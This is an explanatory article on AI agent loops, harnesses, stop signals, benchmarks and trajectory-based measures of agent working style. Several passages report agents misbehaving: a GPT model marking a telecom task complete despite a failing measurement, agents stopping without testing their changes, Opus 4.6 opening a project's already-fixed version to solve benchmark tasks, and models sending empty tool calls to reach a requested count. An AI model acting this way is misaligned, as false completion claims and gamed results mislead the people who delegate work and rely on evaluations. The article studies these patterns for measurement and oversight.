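# How AI agents work and stop: tool calls, turns, premature completion and reliability

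## What happens between a request and an agent's final message

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but the software can open a file, search a database, change a booking or run a program, and then return the result to the model. Companies use agents to repair code and serve customers, and people often leave them to work alone. The person who made the request comes back to a final message, in which the agent usually reports that the job is done. Agents reach that message in very different ways. Some investigate at length before they change anything and check their work afterwards, while others act immediately and then stop.

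### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows between a request and its final message. Software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds to the prompt with a message, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a file to open or an amount to refund. The software runs the call and appends the result to the prompt. The model then reads the whole of the longer prompt and responds again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call.

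Engineers call the software around the model a harness, though some call it a scaffold or framework. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, executes its tool calls and ends the run. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every message, tool call and result.

Some harnesses leave far more to the model than others. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that in nine of them the model picks its own tools and directs its own search. Agentless calls the model at fixed points in a ten-stage pipeline, and in Aider the user chooses the files and the model has no tools to call. A trajectory therefore depends on both the model and the harness. For example, nobody can tell from an Agentless run whether the model would have explored further if the pipeline had allowed it.

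Each pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text, input and output combined, in one call. This limit is its context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may reach it. The simplest agent in Rombaut's study, mini-swe-agent, crashes when it reaches the limit. Several of the others replace the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, warns that specific instructions from early in the run may not survive the summary. If a customer wrote at the start that the money must go back to a card, not to store credit, that instruction could be missing from the agent's prompt later in the run.

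### Counting one run

In an invented case, a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a £40 refund. The shop's agent has tools for looking up customers, orders, payments and policies, and one tool for paying refunds.

| Turn | What the model sends | Tool calls | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer by e-mail address | 1 | Read |
| 2 | Open the order, the payment record and the refund policy | 3, in parallel | Reads |
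| 3 | Refund £40 to the card | 1 | Write |
| 4 | Open the payment record again | 1 | Read, as validation |
| 5 | "I have refunded £40 to your card." | 0 | Final message |

A turn is one pass of the loop, so the run has five turns. It has six tool calls, because the model requested three documents at once in turn 2 and made no calls in turn 5. Five of the calls are reads and one is a write, meaning it changes something. If the model had requested the three documents one at a time, the same six calls would have taken seven turns, and the agent would have looked slower if measured by turns.

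When the model requests several tool calls together, Anthropic's software can run the read-only ones at the same time, but it runs those that change something one after another so that they don't conflict.

The look-up in turn 4 is validation, an action that tests whether the work is right. It counts as validation only because of where it comes in the run. The model used the same tool in turn 2 to gather information, so counting calls by tool name would miss the validation. The same problem arises with coding agents. Rombaut found a dedicated tool for running tests or style checks in only one of the 13 agents. In the others, the model runs any tests through a general tool for executing commands, and mini-swe-agent does everything from reading files to testing them through a single command line.

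Manuals and studies also disagree on what a turn is. Anthropic counts round trips, as above. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the Copilot command-line agent, counts each call to the model and its consequences as one turn. The refund run has five turns by either definition. Bolin counts everything between the user's message and the agent's reply as one turn, so the whole run is one turn with several iterations inside it. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, a turn is a single message or tool call by either the agent or the customer. Read strictly, that definition gives eight turns, including the customer's opening message. Other authors write "step", "cycle" or "iteration". A claim that one agent needs fewer turns than another therefore means little unless the reader knows what its author counted.

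### How a run ends, and who decides

The model usually decides when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined where this decision comes from in 17 agent frameworks, chosen for coverage rather than sampled. In 13 of them, the harness acts on something the model generates. The stop signal is whatever the harness treats as the end of a run. Some frameworks require a deliberate signal. In Hugging Face's smolagents, the model must call a tool named "final_answer", and CAMEL's harness looks for a set phrase in the model's text. In others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the model only has to stop calling tools.

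A model can stop calling tools before finishing its task. Bolin notes that the last message may be a follow-up question to the user. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, marks any reply with text but no tool call as "FINISHED", which its code defines as having completed the current task. Wang and colleagues point out that the same code has a separate status for an agent that is stuck, so a run in which the agent stops calling tools halfway through can be given the wrong status.

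GitHub Copilot distinguishes between the loop stopping and the task being complete. Its harness always emits one event when the loop stops, and emits another only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. In "autopilot" mode, where no user is there to reply, Copilot sends the model an automatic message if the loop stops without the second event. The message says that the model has not marked the task as complete and should carry on, and the loop starts again. This guards against the model pausing partway through a task, but it can't catch an unfinished task that the model marks as complete, because the model still decides when to mark it.

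A run can also end because it reaches a limit on turns or money, which the operator sets in advance and the harness enforces whatever the model is doing. Anthropic's software has no limit unless the developer sets one, and it labels a run that hits the limit as an error. Wang and colleagues describe such a cap as a backstop, "not evidence of task completion", but hitting it is not evidence of failure either. According to Anthropic's guide, only turns with tool calls count towards the cap, while another version of the same documentation, *Agent loop*, also counts the final message. With a cap of four turns, the refund run would end normally under the first rule, but under the second it would end with an error and no message to the customer, although the £40 had already gone back to the card.

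The remaining possibility is a completion check, a test outside the agent's own judgement that must pass before the run counts as finished. The developer who writes the test decides what "finished" means. Few frameworks work this way by default. Only three of the 17 leave the ordinary decision to the harness's own logic, and for one of those, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, the only logic Wang and colleagues record is a cap on iterations. (The documentation of the last framework, CrewAI, was unclear on this point.) Developers can add a check themselves. Anthropic's software, for example, lets them attach code that validates the result when the agent finishes. Aider has a similar check built in. After the model edits a file, the harness runs style checks and tests and sends any errors back for another attempt, up to a set number of times.

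Runs also end because something breaks: a connection fails, the user cancels, or the model refuses to go on.

### Two ways of doing the same job

Suppose two agents receive the same bug report that an online shop prints the wrong date on orders placed just after midnight. The first agent opens the file named in the report, changes one line and says the bug is fixed. It has used three turns and two tool calls.

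The second agent searches for all the code that handles dates and opens the named file in the same turn. It reads three more files from the search results. It runs the tests to reproduce the fault, edits two files, runs the tests again and then writes its message. In total it takes six turns and makes nine calls, and the last call is validation.

The rapid agent did the same job with a fraction of the effort if the fault was only in that one line. But if a second file contained the same fault, it left half the bug in place and reported success. The deliberate agent's extra calls were useful only in the second case, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which case it was.

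An agent's working style is its recurring pattern of planning, looking, acting, checking and stopping. Measuring it takes many tasks, so one pair of runs is not enough. In a 2025 study that Rombaut summarises, Ceka and colleagues followed five coding agents and described several such patterns. Some runs explored heavily, some went straight to a patch, and some built their work around tests.

Rombaut fairly objects that such studies can't always separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. Majgaonkar and colleagues, for example, compared the OpenHands harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Prometheus harness running DeepSeek-V3, so any difference in habits could come from either the harness or the model. The finding that successful runs tend to be shorter is also hard to interpret, since a short run may reflect an efficient search, a harness that cuts runs off early, or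 a small budget. Even one model in one harness may work in different styles depending on its settings. Anthropic's software, for instance, offers five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks.

### Judging success without the agent's word

Researchers need a way to tell which agent actually fixed the bug without relying on the agents' final messages. They use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on agents' habits.

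SWE-bench Verified tests how well agents repair software. It is drawn from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,294 problems that human programmers had already solved in 12 Python projects on GitHub. The scorer applies the agent's changes to the code and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. The agent solves the problem only if all of these tests pass. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes the Verified version as a subset of 500 tasks that people curated for clearer problem statements and more reliable tests, which stay hidden from the agent.

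Hidden tests can be wrong too. OpenAI gave up the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in a statement of 23 February 2026, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, roughly 80 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate does not carry over to the other tasks, because the audit covered those where problems were likely, but a run marked as failed may still contain a correct repair. OpenAI also cited contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training.

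τ²-bench, by Barres and colleagues, tests customer service. A second language model plays the customer in retail, airline and telecom scenarios. In retail and airline, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) sets out, a run passes only if the database is right at the end and the agent has told the customer everything essential, such as a flight time. The second condition does examine the agent's words, but for facts that the customer needed and not for any claim of success. In telecom, small programs inspect the final state, for instance whether the customer's phone has service.

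The simulated customer causes some of the failures counted against an agent. Annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and found that the customer made an error serious enough to block the task in 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline ones and 6% of telecom ones.

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) places a coding agent in a simulated world of apps and people. Wang and colleagues group it with environments whose state a program can read, so a scorer can check what the apps contain after the run instead of relying on the agent's summary.

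In a shop or an office, there is seldom a prepared answer key for checking an agent's work. The person who delegated the task has the final message, a label such as "finished" and, if the harness kept it, the trajectory. In one of Wang and colleagues' τ²-bench telecom runs, a GPT model measured a connection at 27.5 megabits per second where the task required at least 200. The model then called the tool that marks the task as done, and the harness stopped. This was a false success, a claim of completion that the actual state contradicts, and the trajectory contained the measurement that exposed it. But few people will read every line of a run that they delegated to save time, so it matters what they can infer from its broad shape, such as a refund that the agent paid before it opened the order, or a repair that no test followed.

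## Recording an agent's working style from its logs

A short program can extract that broad shape from a trajectory if the harness saved every tool call with its inputs and result. Researchers mostly record seven things, shown here for the two agents that received the bug report about orders placed just after midnight, assuming the deliberate agent's last test run passed.

| Measurement | Rapid agent | Deliberate agent |
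|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3 | 6 |
| Tool calls by type | 1 read, 1 edit | 1 search, 4 reads, 2 edits, 2 test runs |
| Identical calls in a row | 0 | 0 |
| Position of the first change | Call 2 of 2 | Call 7 of 9 |
| Share of validation | 0 of 2 calls | 1 of 9 calls |
| Reversals of earlier work | 0 | 0 |
| Last change tested before stopping | No | Yes |

Most of these entries depend on a counting rule. For example, the deliberate agent ran the same tests twice, but the table gives it no repeats because it edited two files in between. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for consecutive calls with the same tool name and inputs, since an unbroken streak suggests that the agent is stuck. Its harness sends the model a reminder when a streak gets too long. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and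 Golubev, 2026) counts only repeats that fail. An agent that keeps checking whether a download has finished would be treated as stuck under the first rule but would add nothing to the count under the second.

The share of validation depends even more on the rule. The deliberate agent's first test run reproduced the fault, so only the run after the edits was validation. *RecreationWorld* (2026) uses a list of 62 command patterns, such as "make test", to identify test runs, and separates those before the first edit from those after it. It then reports them as a share of shell commands (commands typed into a general command line), leaving out all other tool calls. If the deliberate agent used the shell only for its tests, test runs would make up two of its nine calls but all of its shell commands.

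Counting tool calls misses some validation, because a harness can run checks automatically. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a basic check for errors such as bad syntax in every Python file the model edits, and adds the findings to the result of the edit.

To find out whether an agent tested its last change, the program has to find that change and then look for a passing test anywhere after it. Looking only at the last call can miss the test. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers coding sessions by real users, with almost two million tool calls. The calls just before an agent's reply were most often version-control commands, which save work to the project's history, along with file edits and other shell commands. An agent may well have run the tests one call earlier.

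### Deciding what each call was for

A tool's name is a poor guide to why an agent called it, so researchers have labelled calls by applying fixed rules, using a second language model, or asking the agent itself.

Fixed rules can classify an agent's tool calls by matching patterns in the command and its result. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) turn each run into a string using a set of 13 symbols, which distinguish a first edit from another edit to the same file, and a passed test from a failed one. Badertdinov and Golubev, who work at the AI company Nebius, wrote rules that sort calls into ten kinds and applied them to 143,209 trajectories from 117 models. They compared 500 of the resulting labels with labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. The two sets matched on the main operation in 82.4% of cases, but on the kind of file change (creating,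 editing or deleting) in only 68.8%. No person labelled the calls, so errors that the six models share would go unnoticed.

Rules are poor at distinguishing a short script that reproduces a fault from one that checks a repair, but a language model can judge this from the surrounding calls. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label every call, with separate labels for running the project's own tests and running a throwaway script. Opus 4.6 also separated real errors from harmless ones, such as the error code returned by a text search that finds nothing or a test run that finds a bug. But it was also one of the models under study, and a model's labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes such labels easier to check by tying each one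 to a quotation from the log.

*EPISTEME* (2026) has the agent declare the type of each call as it makes it. In 400 runs by two models, 30% of calls changed something. In the runs by one of them, a Qwen model, a check directly followed 73% of the changes. That figure probably understates how much the model tested, since an agent that edits two files and then runs the tests has a check directly after only one of the edits. The figure also depends on the agent describing its own calls accurately, and an agent's final message has the same weakness.

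The same work can produce different counts, no matter who assigns the labels. Gupta and colleagues noticed that GPT and Gemini models usually write and run a throwaway test in one command, while Claude and Qwen-Coder models write the file in one call and run it in another, so they appear to put more calls into testing.

### Measuring the distance to a correct fix

These labels don't show whether an edit brought the code closer to a solution, but Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built a measure that does. Their study, first published in June 2026 and since updated with newer models, covers 38 models and 153,990 trajectories. All the trajectories come from one harness, Simple Strands Agent, with five attempts at each task. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks with larger repairs than Verified), Deep-SWE (113 tasks with even larger repairs) and Terminal-Bench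 2 (89 command-line tasks).

They treat a fix as a set of changed lines, each of which adds or removes a particular line of text in a particular file. Solution distance is one minus the share of a known correct fix that is already in the code:

*D* = 1 − (lines of the fix already present ÷ all lines of the fix)

The measure starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the code contains the whole fix. Many bugs have more than one correct fix, so it uses the known fix nearest at that moment. Gupta and colleagues collected these fixes from the runs. Their main set of 21 models made 105 attempts at each SWE-bench task, and every attempt that passed the tests supplied a correct fix. No attempt passed on 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, so the only known fix for those was the human programmer's.

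Backtracking is the current distance minus the lowest distance that the run has reached so far. Suppose that a correct fix consists of ten changed lines and an agent makes four edits:

| Edit | Lines of the fix present | Distance | Best distance so far | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1. Writes six lines of the fix | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2. Undoes five of them | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
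| 3. Restores three | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4. Completes the fix | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Edit 3 brings the code closer to the fix, but backtracking stays at 0.2 because the code is still further away than it was after edit 1. Gupta and colleagues average the depth of backtracking over many runs at each point in time. They also calculate the share of edits that increase the distance to the fix, among all edits that change it. In the example, that share is one in four.

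Undoing a correct edit can be useful. On a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, GPT-5.4 made a single edit about halfway through its run, and its distance fell from 1 to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same repair early on, then removed it to see how the code behaved without it, which led it to a second bug in the same file. It fixed both and passed, with its distance going from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0.5 and 0. The benchmark's tests would have accepted its first edit, so the extra work didn't improve its result, though a maintainer might have welcomed the second fix.

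Gemini 3 Flash did worse on a bug in the web framework Django. Its first edit matched a correct fix exactly, but its second replaced that fix with a more complicated condition, and the run failed at a final distance of 0.9. The measure shows a reversal in both Gemini runs, so a person has to read them to learn that the model was experimenting in one and discarded a correct fix in the other.

The distance compares only text, so a correct repair that uses another variable name or puts a condition somewhere else can look far from every known fix. Gupta and colleagues solve this for successful runs by adding each run's own final code to the set of correct fixes, so that the run always ends at 0. This doesn't apply to failed runs, and some may look further from a solution than they were. The distance also ignores extra lines. This is sensible for comments and harmless tidying, but code that contains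 the whole fix and one damaging addition also has a distance of 0, even though it fails the tests.

Gupta and colleagues use software to rebuild the code after each edit. It can follow edits made with editing tools and common shell commands, but it can't fully follow a Python script that rewrites a file. This could hide some reversals by GPT models. In the general-purpose harness that Badertdinov and Golubev studied, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its edits through such scripts. The problem is probably smaller in Gupta and colleagues' data, because they gave GPT models instructions for a patch command that their software can follow.

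A company that wants to measure reversals in its own logs will rarely have a correct fix to compare with. It can instead count the commands that undo edits or restore old versions of files, and divide by the number of edits. Gupta and colleagues used this method as a cross-check and got 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.7% for Opus 4.6, close to the 14.2% and 9.4% of edits that increased the distance from the correct fix.

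### The same score by different routes

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in 80.8% of their attempts at SWE-bench Verified. In the successful runs, average backtracking peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini, about three times as high. The rates at which they went back were much closer, at 9.4% for Opus and 14.2% for Gemini. Opus increasingly used the project's own tests in the second half of its runs, while Gemini relied on throwaway tests almost throughout and ran the project's tests only near the end.

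However, the prompt for Opus on this benchmark included instructions to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests first, while the prompt for Gemini included neither. Gupta and colleagues had found that a target number helped shift Claude models from thinking towards acting. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often sent empty tool calls until they reached the number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for Gemini and Grok. The researchers offer this as practical experience and give no success rates with and without the target. Empty calls are still worth counting separately, because they can make the total number of calls overstate how much work the agent did.

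On SWE-bench Pro, both models had the same prompt and Gemini again backtracked more often than Opus (1.7% of edits against 0.4%), so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both rates are far lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the size of the repairs, since models usually edit one file at a time and a single edit can undo only part of a large fix. The model with the highest rate also changed, from Gemini 3 Flash on Verified (16.9%) to Grok 4.2 on Pro (5.9%). Gupta and colleagues describe their behavioural signatures as stable across benchmarks, which seems too strong for backtracking.

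The public version of SWE-bench Pro lets agents open later versions of each project, including the one with the fix. The logs show that Opus 4.6 opened the fixed version and then solved the task in 4.67% of cases. When Gupta and colleagues removed the later history, its score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed (54.00% to 54.50%). The calls that opened the fix would look like ordinary exploration in a log that recorded only "version-control command", so it helps to log each call's inputs as well as its type.

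Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, had similar scores on Deep-SWE (72.56% and 72.39%) and neither backtracked much, but they made progress at different times. The typical successful GPT run had covered half the distance by 41% of the way through the run. Grok stayed near its starting distance until about 60% of the way through and had covered half the distance by 69%.

These positions are fractions of each run's length, so a late position can mean long investigation before the repair or little testing after it. For example, if two agents both finish their repair at turn 30, but one stops there and the other tests for 30 more turns, the first finished its repair at 100% of its run and the second at 50%.

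Backtracking rates and scores are not correlated across all models. GPT-5.4 backtracked in only 1.3% of its edits on SWE-bench Verified and scored 80.2%, almost the same as Opus and Gemini. But because this comparison is between models and the backtracking figures come only from successful runs, they can't show whether a run with backtracking is more likely to fail.

### A profile in eight numbers

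Badertdinov and Golubev combine several measurements into a profile of each agent, which they call a behavioural vector. Its first four parts describe what kinds of calls the agent makes, and the other four describe their order and how the run ends. The two agents with the midnight bug would have these profiles:

| Part of the profile | What it measures | Rapid agent | Deliberate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
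| Exploration | Calls that list, search or read files | 50% | 56% |
| File reading | Calls that read files | 50% | 44% |
| Writes | Successful changes to files other than tests | 50% | 22% |
| Formal tests | Runs of a recognised test framework, per call | 0% | 22% |
| Variety | How evenly the calls divide among the kinds used | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Switching | How often the next call is of a different kind | 100% | 50% |
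| Inspection after the last write | Whether the agent reviewed its changes with a version-control command | No | No |
| Unverified termination | Whether it changed files and had no passing formal test afterwards | Yes | No |

Reading also counts as exploration, so the first four rows add up to more than 100%. Variety is the Shannon entropy of the calls divided by the maximum entropy for that number of kinds of call. The entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each kind's share of the calls. The rapid agent gets the highest possible values for variety and switching with only two calls, so these two measures mean little for a single short run. Badertdinov and Golubev average them over all of an agent's runs.

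Badertdinov and Golubev tested whether the profiles capture lasting habits by dividing 413 Python projects into two halves. They profiled 111 agents on each half, counting each combination of model, harness and settings, including reasoning effort, as a separate agent. They then matched each profile from one half to the most similar profile from the other. The match was the same agent in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for guessing. They point out that the agents did not all face the same mix of tasks, so the profiles may partly reflect the tasks. In a second test, 16 agents all did the same 111 tasks, across five programming languages, and the match was right in 90.3% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This answers much of the concern about task mix, but the second test used a different profile, which left out formal tests and unverified termination.

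Unverified termination is the measure closest to the worry that an agent will change something and stop without testing it. An agent that checks its work only with a throwaway script still counts as unverified, however thorough the script is, because the measure requires a formal test. But any formal test that passes after the last change is enough, even one that never runs the changed code. The measure also misses an agent that changes nothing and claims success.

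Badertdinov and Golubev deliberately kept success and failure out of the profile, and they give no solve rates for verified and unverified runs. Their work therefore doesn't show whether unverified runs fail more often, though that would be a natural assumption. For now, unverified termination is a reason to look at a run more closely, but it can't be read as a probability of failure.

They report that agents with similar solve rates can work very differently. They found 60 pairs of agents with the same harness and solve rates within one percentage point of each other, and compared each pair on six habits, including the number of calls, the share of exploration and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two habits, and 58 differed on at least three. When they split a single agent's runs at random into two groups, the groups differed on three or more habits in only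 0.8% of cases.

Two agents with the same solve rate may be solving different tasks, so Badertdinov and Golubev also picked three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five runs. On one of them, Opus averaged 69.8 calls and 9.2 test runs, while GPT averaged 20.2 calls and 3.6 test runs. After its last change to the code, Opus made another 8.8 calls on average, and GPT made another 4.4. The extra checking didn't change the result there, but three hand-picked examples can't show that extra checking never matters.

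### How the tools change the counts

Part of what looks like an agent's style comes from the tools it has. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving three models the same 65 repair tasks with six different sets of tools, running each combination ten times for a total of 11,700 runs. The tool sets allowed much the same actions but differed in how the model requested them. In the basic version, the model had only bash, a standard command line. Another version added small dedicated tools for searching, viewing and editing. A third replaced bash with Python, so the model wrote a short program for each action. The researchers inspected 100 of these Python actions and found that 97 matched something the bash agents could already do.

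Each model solved a similar share of tasks with every set of tools, but the number of turns changed a great deal:

| Model | Turns, from bash to Python | Turns, from bash to bash with small tools | Operations per bash turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 to 46 | 64 to 43 | 1.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 to 47 | 56 to 59 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 to 55 | 74 to 80 | 1.50 |

(Xu and colleagues give different bash averages in the two comparisons, so the columns are best read separately.)

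Python saved turns because the models did more work in each one. The small tools had mixed effects, and the last column suggests why. Sonnet already tended to combine several operations in one bash command, such as searching for a word and printing the lines around it, so it needed more turns when each operation had its own tool. Qwen combined operations less often, so separate tools added fewer turns. With the small tools, it also made fewer edits that left the code broken (0.19 per run, down from 1.64 with bash), and it had spent some of its bash turns repairing its own errors.

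The experiment changes the tools but keeps the model and tasks the same, so it supports a causal claim, unlike most comparisons of working style. Someone who saw only the logs might conclude that the Python agents were quicker and less thorough, when the same model had put more actions in each command. Counting the operations inside each command, as Xu and colleagues did for bash, reduces this problem.

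Tools can also change how widely an agent searches. One of the six sets included a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language and passes them to a second copy of the model, which searches with bash. With this tool, Sonnet read 64% of the files relevant to the task, up from 58%, and the other two models also read more of them. They opened more irrelevant files as well. A single call to this tool can lead to several searches by the second copy, so a log of the main agent alone would understate the exploration.

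Commercial harnesses differ in the same way. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a general-purpose harness and 92.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anyone counting edits by tool name would see a large change in habits, even though the model may have done much the same work.

### Logs from other kinds of work

All of these figures come from coding, where files have versions and projects have tests. Even within coding, the categories don't always fit. For Terminal-Bench 2, Gupta and colleagues had to rewrite part of their labelling scheme because the tasks come without a project test suite. They also couldn't measure solution distance there because they had no reference fixes in a suitable form. Badertdinov and Golubev expect other fields would need new categories too.

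Most of the seven measurements are easy to apply to the agent that refunded the broken kettle. The refund is both the first and the last change, at call 5 of 6. Reopening the payment record counts as validation if the log includes the result and the record shows £40 going to the right card. Reversals need more care. A coding agent can usually undo an edit before anyone sees it, but if a shop's agent refunds the wrong order and then takes the money back, the customer sees both payments. A shop agent's log should record each reversal separately, with its time and amount, because an average rate would hide the one that led to a complaint.

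## Comparing step and call counts fairly

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed runs were longer on average than successful ones in all three coding-agent harnesses it studied. The gap ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks, to 82.5% for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. But agents also take longer over hard tasks and fail at them more often, so the extra turns may come from the task and not from anything the agent did badly. These figures alone therefore don't justify cutting off every unusually long run.

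### The same runs compared in two ways

In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção tested this explanation on 9,374 trajectories from public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The trajectories came from 19 coding agents, which combined 14 models with eight harnesses. Almost every agent had attempted each of the 500 tasks once. The researchers count steps. A step is one action by the agent and the software's response, so it is close to a turn.

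The first comparison was between each agent's failed runs and its own successful ones. The failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by between 14.0% (GPT-5 in OpenHands) and 111.9% (LM-32B in SWE-agent).

They then compared runs on the same task, excluding the 29 tasks that every agent solved and the 55 that none did. That left 416 tasks with both successes and failures. On these, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

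Both results can be true because task difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the length of a run and its chance of success. All 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved. An agent's failures come mostly from hard tasks, where its runs tend to be long whether they succeed or fail, and its successes mostly from easy ones.

Suppose, in an invented example, that one agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each:

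| Task | Successful runs | Their average turns | Failed runs | Their average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Hard | 2 | 62 | 8 | 56 |
| Both together | 10 | 30 | 10 | 48.4 |

Within each task, the successful runs are longer than the failures, by four turns on the easy task and six on the hard task. Pooling the two tasks makes the failures look 18.4 turns longer, because eight of the ten failures come from the hard task. A rule that stopped every run at 50 turns would catch many of the failures, but it would also stop at least one of the agent's two successes on the hard task.

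In the example, the same agent made all 20 runs, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each agent and task, so their successful and failed runs on a task always come from different agents. If stronger agents work for longer, that would produce the reversal even if no agent gained anything from its extra steps. The finding is a good reason to stop treating long runs as bad runs, but it doesn't show that an agent would do better by working for longer.

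Comparing successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task requires repeated runs. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used published trajectories from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, three times each. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Lee compared which tools these runs used, not how long they were. For each task, Lee made a reference list of the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Each run's score was the number of tools that appeared in both the run and the reference list, divided by the number that appeared in either. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, and the difference only became detectable in the second half of the runs.

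Lee argues that straying from the usual tools causes failure, since runs differ only by chance in the model's sampling. This rules out differences in skill or difficulty as explanations, but a mistake, such as misreading a file, could still lead an agent both to unusual tools and to a wrong result.

### Habits that went with success

Two runs with similar step counts can contain very different work. On one Django task in the SWE-agent harness, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

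Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore looked at how the agents spent their steps and compared each habit with the share of tasks the agent solved. They used rank correlations (ρ), which range from −1 for exactly opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones.

| Habit | Rank correlation with solve rate |
|---|---|
| Later first edit | +0.68 |
| More of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| More of the run spent on validation | +0.50 |

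Claude 3 Opus, which solved the fewest tasks, edited immediately, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until step 9.4 on average. Waiting to edit and making few edits in the first ten steps should not count as two independent findings. They are nearly the same measurement, because an agent that waits nine steps before editing has only one of those ten left for edits.

A low validation count does not always mean a weak agent. The Trae harness with the Doubao model solved 78.5% of the tasks and spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation. The most successful agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar harness, solved 79.2% and spent 39.3% of its steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that Doubao writes correct fixes without needing to test them. Their fixed labelling rules may also have missed some of its tests, though they give no evidence of this.

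They also checked whether agents adjust their habits to the task. Six agents, three in SWE-agent and three in OpenHands, behaved much the same whether the human programmer's fix was small or large. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands always waited until about step 9.5 to start. The strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation at every size of fix, compared with 12–19% for the weak ones.

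The same study shows, however, that the size of a fix is a poor measure of difficulty. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. In all twelve, the best agent found the right file, but it usually fixed the symptom and left the cause in place. Agents took more steps on tasks with lower solve rates, but it is less clear whether they also divided up their work differently on the hardest ones.

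Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags runs in which the agent starts editing too soon. But if an agent opens nearly every run the same way, the flags will mostly reflect which agent is running. The monitor would flag almost every run by Claude 3 Opus, including the successful ones, and almost none by Claude 4 Sonnet. It would be useful for a single agent only if early editing were more common in that agent's failures than in its successes, and the correlations across 19 agents don't establish this.

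Many of the 19 agents also use old models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and the solve rates range from 15.1% to 79.2%. A better model may both read more before it edits and write better fixes. This would produce the correlations even if the extra reading made no difference, so forcing GPT-4 to wait until step nine to edit might not improve its solve rate.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

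Several of the 19 agents share a model, and several share a harness. Mehtiyev and Assunção counted how often two such agents both solved a task or both failed it.

| What the two agents share | Share of tasks with the same result |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% |
| SWE-agent harness | 47–85% |
| OpenHands harness | 66–88% |

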